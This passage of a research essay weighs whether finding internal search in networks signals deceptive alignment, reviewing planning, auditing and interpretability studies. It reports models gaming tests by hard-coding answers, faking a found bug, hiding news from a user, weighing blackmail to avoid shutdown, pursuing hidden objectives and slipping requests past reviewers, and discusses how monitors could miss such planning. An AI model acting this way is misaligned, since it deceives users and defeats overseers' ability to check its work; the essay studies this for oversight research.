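When a model does write out its search, an overseer would like to know whether that search decided the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, where players may use any empty square. They ran a tournament among 27 language models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, since the other 13 return only summaries.

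GPT-5 converted the written reasoning for each of 9,696 turns into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it. In a sample of 140 turns, 75% of the trees exactly matched the ones a person made, and most of the mismatches were small. Models that wrote larger trees won more often. Breadth, the number of first moves considered, predicted winning, and adding depth did not improve the prediction. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1 to 3.5 turns, depending on the model. Earlier research, using a different method, estimated 4 to 6 turns for human players.

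Chen and colleagues then compared two explanations of how the models chose moves. In the full-tree explanation, a model scores the positions at the ends of its lines and works backward, assuming that the opponent picks the reply worst for the model. In the myopic explanation, it scores only the position right after each candidate move. Suppose move A looks worth 5 at first, but the opponent has a reply that lowers its value to −3, while move B looks worth 2 and is worth at least 1 after any reply. A full-tree player would choose B and a myopic player would choose A.

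The myopic explanation fitted better than the full-tree one for every model the researchers could fit. When the two predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic explanation was right 1,236 times and the full-tree explanation 512 times. The scoring rule could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general rule. The myopic explanation still fitted better, although three models now gave some weight to deeper positions.

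They also applied ablation to the text of the reasoning. They removed paragraphs, gave the model the shortened version as its own reasoning, and recorded how often it changed its move. The table gives the results for the three models they tested. In every row, they also removed the paragraphs that announce the final decision.

| What else the researchers removed | First model | Second model | Third model |
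|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything on the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The chosen move's analysis, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Deleting the written case for a move often changes the move, so the written reasoning clearly matters. But the shallow paragraphs alone are nearly enough to restore the move, which suggests that the deeper lines have little effect. The first row also shows that two of the models still played the same move more than 60% of the time after all the text about it was deleted, so they could often reach it from the board and whatever reasoning remained.

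The experiment may understate the influence of deep lines. A model might work through several replies and then write a final paragraph saying that a move looks strong. Because that paragraph mentions only the first move, the experiment wouldn't remove it, and the conclusion of the deeper analysis would remain. The results also come from one game in which the models seldom looked far ahead. Still, two kinds of evidence agree, and the pattern resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, where look-ahead favoured a move that the network didn't play.

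### Correct moves with false reasons

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to teach much smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a simpler game, noughts and crosses. They rewarded legal moves, the correct format and the best move. Their strongest model went from choosing a best move 8% of the time to about 76%.

That model sometimes wrote out look-ahead. In one example, it is O's turn on a board with rows O O X, X X _ and _ O X, where _ marks an empty square. The model wrote that O should take the empty square in the second row, that X would then have to block in the centre, and that O could force a win. This plan is impossible because X already occupies the centre. The model also misdescribed the board, although its move was optimal.

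Choosing an optimal move shows little here, because X wins on the next turn whichever of the two empty squares O takes, so both moves count as optimal. Across positions with at most two legal moves, a random legal move is optimal 76% of the time. A better example has X to move, with X at both ends of the middle row and the centre empty. Taking the centre wins at once and is the only optimal move. The model took it, but wrongly explained that it would complete a diagonal.

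Nagar and Tan present these as hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often it happens. They also measured the network more systematically, using probes before and after training. Both times, the probes could tell perfectly whose turn it was, but they were much worse at reading the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it. The model's play improved greatly, but this information became no easier for the probes to read.

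The researchers also took pairs of boards with different best moves and patched activations from one board into the other, at the position where the model gives its answer. When they patched layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch at three earlier layers had no effect. The late layers therefore carry information that decides the move, but the experiment doesn't show how the model worked it out.

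### Where an inspector would have to look

Nagar and Tan probed the model at the last word of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, and they acknowledge that this would miss any mechanism the model builds while it writes. A check during training would miss the same mechanisms if it examined only the prompt, or only one pass at a time. To catch search that the model writes out, an inspector would have to follow the activations across the whole answer and find out what each pass takes from the words before it.

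Reading the text is easier, but the text isn't a reliable account of the decision. The four-in-a-row models wrote out lines that barely affected their moves, and the noughts-and-crosses model gave false reasons for a good move. Cutting and restoring paragraphs is a better test because it measures which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on, though it can't reveal a reason the model never wrote down.

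The argument that long plans have to appear in writing also doesn't apply to short ones. Nobody has measured how many steps of reasoning deception requires. The robot in Hubinger and colleagues' example only needs to compare going to one corner now with going there after training stops, and that comparison might easily fit within the few steps that models can already do in a single pass.

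## Is internal search too common to warn of anything?

Most of the networks in the experiments above look ahead, but none of the researchers suggests that their network deceives its trainers. The table rates the evidence on the five claims set out earlier, from whether a network represents a future step to whether it keeps the same skill when someone replaces its objective. For the language models, the last column covers only the studies of planning.

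| Network | Representation | Use | Comparison | Scoring | Replacement | Suspected of deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | strong | strong in forcing positions | partial | little | untested | no |
| Sokoban agents | strong | strong | good | partial | weak | no |
| Cheese-seeking maze agent | cheese's position, no future steps | position only | none | none | partial, for locations | no, though it pursues an unintended goal |
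| Maze-solving transformers | map, no future steps | map only | untested | untested | untested | no |
| Tree-climbing transformer | strong | strong | little, as there is one route | none | only through the prompt | no |
| Graph-searching transformers | good | good | partial | yes or no only | only through the prompt | no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, on couplets | good | good | suggestive | none | untested | no |
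| Open language models, on rhymes and articles | good | good over a few words | one case | none | untested | no |

Six of the eight have look-ahead. Only the Sokoban agents provide good evidence of comparison, and none of the eight clearly applies an explicit objective to its plans.

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a deceptive model must know that some process is selecting it. A chess network receives a board and returns probabilities for moves, so it has no way to learn that it is being selected. The table gives a rough idea of how often harmless networks plan, but it doesn't show how often deceptive ones do.

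### Where the researchers looked

These networks are a poor sample of trained networks in general, because researchers picked tasks that reward planning. Jenner writes that, before he began, he was fairly convinced that any network as strong at chess as Leela's had to do something like search. Chess appealed to him partly because it seemed to favour learned search without guaranteeing it. Even in chess, his team's results were noisy until they filtered out the easier puzzles. Players who don't plan do badly at Sokoban, and the tree and graph transformers were trained only to find paths. Researchers would probably find planning much less often in a random sample of networks, including ones that filter spam or transcribe speech.

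The count could also be too low. Taufeeque and colleagues had to study the weights of their Sokoban agent in detail to find search in it, and such a study would be far harder for a large language model.

The models that an overseer would most want to check are also much more capable than the ones in the table. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the longest tasks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the time would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It is hard to see how a system could do that without some form of planning. But such a system writes a lot of text as it works, and much of the planning may happen there. Nobody knows how often it searches within a single forward pass.

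### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of models are deceptive, that 95% of deceptive models search internally, and that 90% of harmless ones do too. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and 95 of those search. Of the 9,900 harmless models, 8,910 search, which makes 9,005 models that search in total. Finding search in a model therefore raises the chance that it is deceptive from 1% to about 1.05%.

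Now suppose that the inspector could look for some narrower sign, which appears in only 50% of deceptive models and 1% of harmless ones.

| Sign | Deceptive models with it | Harmless models with it | Chance that a model with it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | 95 of 100 | 8,910 of 9,900 | 1.05% |
| The narrower sign | 50 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 34% |

The narrower sign misses half of the deceptive models, and it is still far more informative about the ones it flags. Bayes' rule explains why:

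odds after = odds before × (share of deceptive models with the sign ÷ share of harmless models with it)

The factor in brackets is about 1.06 for search and 50 for the narrower sign. Search could reach 50 only if fewer than 2% of harmless models searched.

The 1% starting estimate matters much less. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, that gradient descent probably leads to deceptive models by default. Somebody who agreed might start at 50% instead, and finding search would move them to 51%.

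The narrower sign could be the kind of options a model considers. Hudson thinks it may be possible to identify these options and recognise the ones associated with deception or seizing power. A model that weighs "behave well until training ends" as an option for itself would be much more alarming than one that weighs two rook moves. Even this sign would need careful interpretation, because a language model may well represent the same idea while reading an essay about AI safety.

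### Does training favour search at all?

The 90% figure would be far too high if training seldom produced search. Hubinger and colleagues expected search partly because it can compress a policy. When a task demands a very complicated policy, a network that works out good behaviour as needed can have a shorter description than one that stores every response.

Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post. He argues that human programmers want short descriptions because their time costs more than computer time. A short program can be very inefficient. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it is hopelessly slow. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence, to get the best approximate answer within those limits.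 Search uses computation and memory that could have gone into better stored responses, and Vendrov doesn't think gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this.

Vendrov allows for exceptions where a task has few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes, because shortcuts don't work there and search is relatively efficient. The Sokoban agents seem close to this exception because they trained on computer-generated levels. They are the clearest case of search in the table, but they don't refute Vendrov, who could have accepted them in advance. They also give little reason to expect search in a network trained on text.

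John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made two replies. First, he argued that some heuristics serve many goals. A person solving a maze can start by ignoring the walls and preferring directions that shorten the straight-line distance to the destination, which helps wherever the route starts and ends. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics for its environment and use it in a general search, which would take much less computation than trying options blindly. Second, he argued that a search procedure can call itself to solve part of a problem. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can do both if it accepts any pair of cities. A single reusable procedure needs fewer parameters than many special ones.

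Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Wentworth calls a process search if it takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, however few candidates it examines. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. He points out that people solving hard problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which he wouldn't call very search-like. He says even Gauss–Jordan elimination would count as search on Wentworth's definition, though it solves a set of linear equations directly and never evaluates a possible answer. This matters for inspection because tests that look for comparison between candidates might all miss a general problem-solver of Wentworth's kind.

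*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds an argument based on network architecture. It distinguishes direct optimization, such as tree search, which works out an answer to the situation at hand, from amortised optimization, which learns a mapping from situations to answers in advance. A single pass through a trained network is amortised. A direct optimizer could still form inside the mapping, but a powerful one is hard to build in a pass of fixed length with no loops or branching. The post presents this argument tentatively and says that larger networks or new designs may change it. The recurrent Sokoban network already has loops, one of the features that a fixed-length pass lacks.

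If these sceptics are right, fewer harmless models search, so finding search is stronger evidence of deception, though the gain is modest. If 95% of deceptive models still search but the share of harmless models that do falls from 90% to 20%, finding search raises the chance of deception from 1% to 4.6%. The pressure against search would presumably act on deceptive models as well. If 30% of them search and the harmless share stays at 20%, the chance rises only to 1.5%.

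### What a clean result would be worth

Finding no search in a model might still be useful evidence. In the original example, 5 of the 100 deceptive models and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones don't search. A model that doesn't search therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive, half the 1% chance it had before the check, but only about one model in ten falls into this group.

The check works much better if search is strictly necessary for deception. All 100 deceptive models would then search, so a model without search could not be deceptive. But clearing a model on that basis is only safe if the inspector never overlooks search. If the inspector misses it in one searching model in ten, the check clears 10 deceptive models and 1,881 harmless ones, and the chance that a cleared model is deceptive is back to 0.5%.

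The inspector might also miss search more often in deceptive models, perhaps because it works on more abstract options there. Suppose the inspector misses it in half of the deceptive models that use it, and still in a tenth of the others. The check then clears 50 deceptive models and the same 1,881 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 2.6% chance of being deceptive, which is higher than before the check.

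Hudson argues that showing conclusively that a network doesn't search would be useful even if deception doesn't strictly require search. It would imply that the network generalises less well, which could make deception less likely. Conjecture's distinction between direct optimizers and learned mappings supports this. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave quite unlike anything it did before, whereas a learned mapping is limited by how well it generalises from its training. But Hudson also thinks that a bundle of heuristics that imitates search deserves as much attention as search itself. Inspectors would therefore have to rule out the imitation too, and it is hard to say how they would recognise it.

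### If deception requires search

There is a decent argument that deception requires some internal search or planning. Hubinger's talk describes the extra reasoning that a deceptive model has to do. A model that simply wants what its trainers want can act on that directly, but a model that wants gold coins in the long run must first infer that pleasing the trainers now will get it more coins later. This takes at least look-ahead, and it also takes comparison if the model considers taking coins today instead.

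The weak point in the argument that deception requires search is that a model need not repeat the inference every time. It might make the inference once in a long piece of written reasoning and act on the conclusion afterwards, or training might turn the conclusion into a habit. Hubinger and colleagues define deceptive alignment to cover only systems that search, so search is necessary by definition. The question is then whether something outside that definition is equally dangerous.

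If deception does require search, search could appear long before deception. The plans of Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent became readable within the first fifth of its training. Hubinger suggests in the talk that an inspector could use the time between the two to look at the rough goals a model has picked up and try to improve them.

Whether early inspection can change the outcome depends on how path-dependent training is. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models depending on what each one learns first, so an early correction could lead to a different model. Under low path dependence, training converges on much the same simple solution regardless of what happened earlier, so a correction would do little unless it changed what training favours. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both quite possible.

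His account of the path to deception also makes the buffer look narrower near its end. He imagines a model that has learned a rough goal, such as reaching gold coins, and understands its training well. Gradient descent then has to make only one change, extending the goal from the current episode to the indefinite future. The model can already work out that this gives it a reason to play along with training, so its score improves at once. The search would have been present for a long time by then, so an overseer would have received the same alarm throughout, with no sign that the dangerous step was near.

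### The same search in honest and deceptive models

The objection to search as a sufficient sign comes from the same talk, and it is hard to answer. Hubinger pictures a model as a model of the world, an optimization procedure and an objective. He then compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training:

- An *internally aligned* model has the trainers' objective written into it.
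- A *corrigibly aligned* model is built to find out what the trainers want and then do it.
- A *deceptively aligned* model has some other long-term objective and does what the trainers want for the sake of that.

All three need essentially the same understanding of the world and the same optimization procedure, because they have to solve the same hard tasks. They differ in their objectives. In the invented example, search would appear in every deceptive model and every harmless one, so finding it would leave the chance of deception at 1%.

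Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly into parts, and he uses the picture only because it is simple enough to analyse. The comparison would be less clear in a messier model, but search would not obviously be any better a way to tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

Jenner came to a similar judgment about his own result. He considers the evidence of look-ahead in Leela clear and scientifically interesting, but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He started the project partly to study learned search in a real network and partly to find out whether it arises naturally, but he estimates that each reason made up only about 10% of his motivation. This was mainly because he never expected to find search with a compact, explicit objective. He argues that the usual safety reasons for caring about learned search apply to that kind of search, which could be given a new goal,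 and he doubts that Leela has it.

He is also sceptical that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would help safety by itself. Knowing roughly that a network searches might help an inspector find the parts that matter, but probes could probably find them more easily.

Others see more value in a positive finding. Hudson writes that discovering general search in a model would be a warning shot, showing that the risk from learned optimization is real, and would give researchers a system to experiment on. That would benefit the field but would be little help in deciding whether to keep training that particular model. NicholasKees and janus also point out that nobody has a good picture of which learned algorithms should cause concern.

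### Deception from ordinary skills

The argument from deep deceptiveness, mentioned near the start, goes further and traces deception to general problem-solving itself. Its author illustrates this with a story, but admits that the details are unlikely.

An AI system designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its trainers have taught it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. The system finds that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. This happens because people read long instructions carefully before allowing them, but the system's training stops it from reasoning about this, so it keeps getting stuck. Another part of the system detects this and uses a method that has worked on other stuck problems. It translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches the graph for a solution. The solution is to send a dozen small requests first and then submit the long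 one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the careful reviewers without the system having any thought that looks deceptive.

Search is essential to this deception, so the story is consistent with the claim that deception requires search. But the system had already learned the same graph search on strategy games and network routing, and an inspector watching for search would have found it then, in harmless use. The inspector would have had to either reject the system, and with it the ability to play games and route traffic, or accept it and dismiss the warning months before the deception.

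The story is also relevant to the buffer. Gradient descent changes a model gradually, but skills that developed gradually on harmless problems can combine in a single new situation. Training a system never to combine useful skills in new ways would severely limit its abilities, whereas training it to avoid openly deceptive thoughts reduces them only slightly.

This objection applies to other precursors as well as search. Developers could still address it by building a system with goals that deception wouldn't help it achieve, or by understanding the system's reasoning well enough to notice when harmless skills begin to combine in a harmful way. Watching for search might help a little with the second approach, if the inspector could also follow what the system is using search to do.

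### Going wrong without search

A network can also do harm without internal search. *Malign generalization without internal search* gives the example of a lunar lander that trained only with red landing pads. It applies three fixed rules: thrust one way if the red ground is to the left, the other way if it is to the right, and evenly if it is directly below. If somebody paints a crater red and the real pad blue, the lander steers competently into the crater, even though there are no candidates or scores to find inside its network.

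Such a simple agent poses little threat, so the post extends the idea. The outer program could keep its fixed rules but call powerful subroutines, including ones that search, such as a route planner. The flaw would be in the rules that decide when to call them. An inspector would find a search for the fastest route to Paris, see that it works correctly, and miss the flaw.

Hubinger replied to the post that this is still optimization, with an objective that depends on the situation, and that a fixed set of such rules should be fairly easy to interpret. He also thinks, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk do need optimization. He worries more about the case in which the objective and the optimization keep changing each other. The post's author answered that anyone can describe any system, even a calculator, as maximising something, and that the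 description adds nothing unless it predicts more than the program itself does. In practice, a tool that assumes one well-defined objective probably wouldn't have found the fault in the lander.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) avoids the dispute by defining the failure without assuming anything about a network's internal structure, and it gives examples that involve no reinforcement learning. This is the right approach for studying unintended goals in general. Deceptive alignment is a narrower failure in which a system behaves well for the sake of a later aim, and the lander doesn't do that.

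Ordinary dishonesty doesn't need search either. Hubinger's talk gives the example of a language model that repeats a programming mistake because it appears so often in the training data, even though the model in some sense knows the correct code. The model produces this false output without any plan.

Even when deception involves planning, a model might not plan within a single forward pass but search across passes through the text it writes, as the earlier graph-searching transformer did. Conjecture's post raises the possibility that a model could encode extra information in its words for later passes to use, so that reading the text would not reveal the search. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* raises the opposite concern, that a model could plan entirely inside the network and scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. A check for internal search is aimed at this kind of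 planning and would not detect search spread across passes.

### The price of rejecting planners

A check is only useful if developers can act on it. In the invented example, rejecting every model that searches would remove 95 of the 100 deceptive models along with 8,910 harmless ones. The 990 harmless models that remain would probably be worse at tasks that need planning. The Sokoban agent solved far fewer levels when researchers disrupted its plans, and an agent that never formed plans would presumably do badly too.

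Developers might instead try to prevent search by limiting how much computation a model can do. Hubinger considered a related idea in the talk: favouring fast models would count against deceptive ones, because their extra reasoning makes them slightly slower than honest ones. He doubts that this approach would be competitive. In experiments on language models trained to translate, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger models, which use more computation, generalised better. That result concerns size in general and doesn't isolate search, but it suggests that limiting computation to remove unwanted reasoning would remove useful reasoning too.

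A milder policy would treat the onset of search as a reason to begin more laborious checks, for long-range goals and for knowledge of the training process, and would reject only models that failed them. This avoids most of the lost capability. But it saves little work if search tends to appear as early as it did in Sokoban, where these checks would have covered about four-fifths of training or more. Their value would then depend on whether an inspector who has found a planner can also find out what it is planning for.

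## Can a planner found inside a network be read for its goal?

An inspector who finds a planner inside a network still has to learn its goal. John Wentworth described the best case in his 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. If interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, produced excellent tools, developers could find a model's search process and set its goal directly, instead of relying on training to instil the right one.

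### Setting the goal by hand

The plan needs two assumptions. One is that the model has an internal concept for something people would be happy to see it pursue, such as what the user intends. This is a version of what alignment researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is that Hubinger and colleagues are right about mesa-optimizers, and that the model develops a general-purpose search whose target can change. Given both, developers would take three steps:

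1. Find the model's concept for the target they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or overwrite its input, so that it looks for whatever that concept picks out.

For example, a model's search might look for answers that graders will rate highly. Developers would overwrite that target with the model's own concept of what the user intends, and the model would keep its skill at finding answers. The edits that sent the maze agent to a false cheese position were a crude version of this, in which the target was a location and no search had been identified.

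Wentworth acknowledges several difficulties. Developers would probably have to express the target in the model's own internal vocabulary, which may suit "what the user intends" better than "human values". They would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, or a misaligned system might appear first. Somebody would still have to choose the right target, and he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. He claims that the method would close the gap between the objective people choose and the one the model acquires. A later critique, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, casts doubt on expressing the target in the model's vocabulary, because the model's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy.

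An inspector could use the same machinery to read the goal without changing it. If a search has a place for its target, whatever that place contains is the goal. Most objections to retargeting therefore also apply to reading goals this way.

### Is there a place for the goal?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic pointed out that a network with only 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and most of the work would be deciding which plans to generate. Changing the standard the network uses to choose among ten plans does little good if it generated all ten to serve the old goal.

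Wentworth replied, much as he did to Vendrov, that one set of heuristics can serve many goals in the same environment. Another commenter offered the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. It speeds up its search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Neither those rules nor its table of solved endgames would help it collect as many pawns as possible. With that goal, the search would still work but would lose most of its strength.

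For networks that have only ever had one goal, the evidence favours the Stockfish picture. The Sokoban agent's preference for targets is spread over many weights. Jenner doubts that Leela has a replaceable goal and expects any search in it to involve many chess-specific heuristics. That seems reasonable, since Leela was trained only to choose good chess moves, so a replaceable goal would have served no purpose. A language model is a better candidate for having one, because every prompt can set it a different task.

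Flexibility also creates a problem, which emerged when the critic asked what kind of system Wentworth had in mind. The system could be a single large search for a single goal, or another part of it could pick subgoals and pass them to a search routine. Wentworth meant something close to the second, and compared it to a person at work. Over a couple of years, one man's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He used the same problem-solving ability for each task. Wentworth would retarget only the "outermost call", the search that sets the subgoals for all the others.

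An inspector who reads the target of whichever search is running would usually find a subgoal. In the earlier route-planning example, a snapshot might show "Sacramento" when the destination is Seattle. This matters for detecting deception because a model that behaves well to protect another goal would spend nearly all its time on the ordinary subgoals its trainers gave it. The inspector would have to trace those subgoals back to whatever chose them, and the part that chose them might not be a search. The critic wondered why training wouldn't have built a fixed goal into that part of the system, but accepted the design as plausible.

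### Finding a hidden objective without finding a planner

Inspectors may be able to discover a model's goal without first finding a planner. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a problem into a model and other teams, who aren't told what it is, try to find it. Their model had been trained to treat reward models, the networks that score answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement, as having a fixed set of biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water and recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to these biases and concealed this. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

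Human auditors can play such a game only once, so a team at Anthropic gave it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent, with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning helped most. In one run, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model had an unusual preference for bottled water. The agent asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

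The researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them, so the results may look better than they should. But the agents' method is still informative, because they reached the answer without looking for a search process. They found an odd association inside the model, guessed what it meant and tested the guess by asking questions.

Internal tools do less well across a wider range of models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses. It counted as successful if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't look inside the model at all. They used a helper model to generate many varied prompts:

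| What the investigator could add to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many opening phrases that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

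Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sometimes the tool found the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. An internal feature for the format of competitive programming problems was active, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

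Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are habits, such as flattery, rather than goals that a model pursues by planning. Researchers also implanted them through narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. So *AuditBench* is a fair way to compare methods for finding concealed behaviour, but weak evidence of how well they would work on a planner with its own goal.

### Reading the words a model might say

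A newer tool, described in Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes closer to showing a model's unspoken reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The paper claims only that part of a language model's activations plays a similar functional role, and it takes no position on whether models experience anything.

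Their Jacobian lens estimates which words the current activations dispose the model to say, now or later. Let h be the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h_final the last layer's activations at that position or a later one. For each layer, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions in a thousand texts. This matrix records how a small change in h typically carries through to the end of the network. Multiplying the current activations by J and applying the model's normal output stage gives a score for every word. The logit lens, which researchers also used on Leela, amounts to leaving J out. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones.

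The top-scoring words often name steps that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with one hidden step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

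The lens also showed look-ahead in a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," it displayed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" also changed "coming" to "morning." This supports the earlier "rabbit" result by a different method, though it is again one example in a closed model.

In another experiment, the model had to choose between repeating its last choice and switching. The prompt named both strategies and said whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. Only the strategy that suited the outcome was strongly present in the readout, and replacing it with the other reversed the choice. An inspector could therefore have read the plan before the model acted on it, but could not have seen how the model compared the two strategies, if it did, because the readout contained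 little sign of the rejected one.

### Words without a verdict

The researchers applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?". The words never appeared in a version without the objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model that had it.

This is a success, since the signal appeared on prompts unrelated to the model's aim. But an auditor still couldn't identify the objective from the two words alone, because a model built to detect bias in reward models might have the same words active. The researchers also knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would have to notice them among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and the other words that usually dominate at that point.

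An earlier signal came from a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and finally with safety training. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's reply. These words already appeared after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it.

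A precursor needs this kind of timing, and getting it did not require finding a search process. But the documents were about cheating, so they could have put those words in the model's activations whether or not the model had adopted cheating as an aim.

The clearest example of a model representing a concept without deciding to act on it comes from a test where Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant. The model read that an executive was having an affair, and then that the same executive planned to shut the model down that day. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "survival", "threatening" and the beginning of "blackmail". A monitor looking for those words would have raised an alarm, but the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

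The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, and in most of the others it declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Any ablation disturbs the model, which could explain some of the change, but the model's good behaviour seems to have depended partly on its belief that the situation wasn't real. The researchers could not have learned this from the list of words alone, because it included words for both blackmail and a test but didn't show how the two were related.

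The researchers acknowledge this limit and describe the readout as a flat collection of concepts, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model combines them. The basic lens also shows only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name might not show up clearly.

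Some computation bypasses these representations. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might likewise become so well practised that it never appears in the readout. A search check has the same weakness, since a model that once reasoned its way to deception could later deceive by habit.

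### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to include this sort of evidence in system cards, the safety test reports they publish with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model searched for news of interpretability research and received fake reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these out and told the user about made-up progress instead. Anthropic's analysis concluded that the model internally represented the omission as concealment or deception.

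The July 2026 paper returned to the same episode. While the model was reading the false reports, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the paper concluded that the model had taken the reports for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack it. Both accounts may be true, but an overseer would want to treat a model that is hiding news from its user very differently from one that is refusing to be manipulated.

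In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, and tried to estimate how often the model suspects a test without saying so. Suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. According to the card, noticing something artificial may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing these representations also impairs its ability to recognise misuse.

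The closest case to catching an unspoken plan early also comes from Opus 4.6. During an internal coding session, the model could not find a bug it had been asked to look for, so it decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before its text mentioned deception. The warning came only moments before the act, and the example is a single session that the researchers picked out.

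The summary *White-Box Interpretability* lists features that Anthropic's tools found inside Claude Mythos Preview, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such a feature could be active because the model is manipulating somebody, because it has noticed somebody else doing so, or because it is reading a spy novel. To tell which, an inspector would need to know how the model uses the feature on that occasion.

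### Is it enough to use what works?

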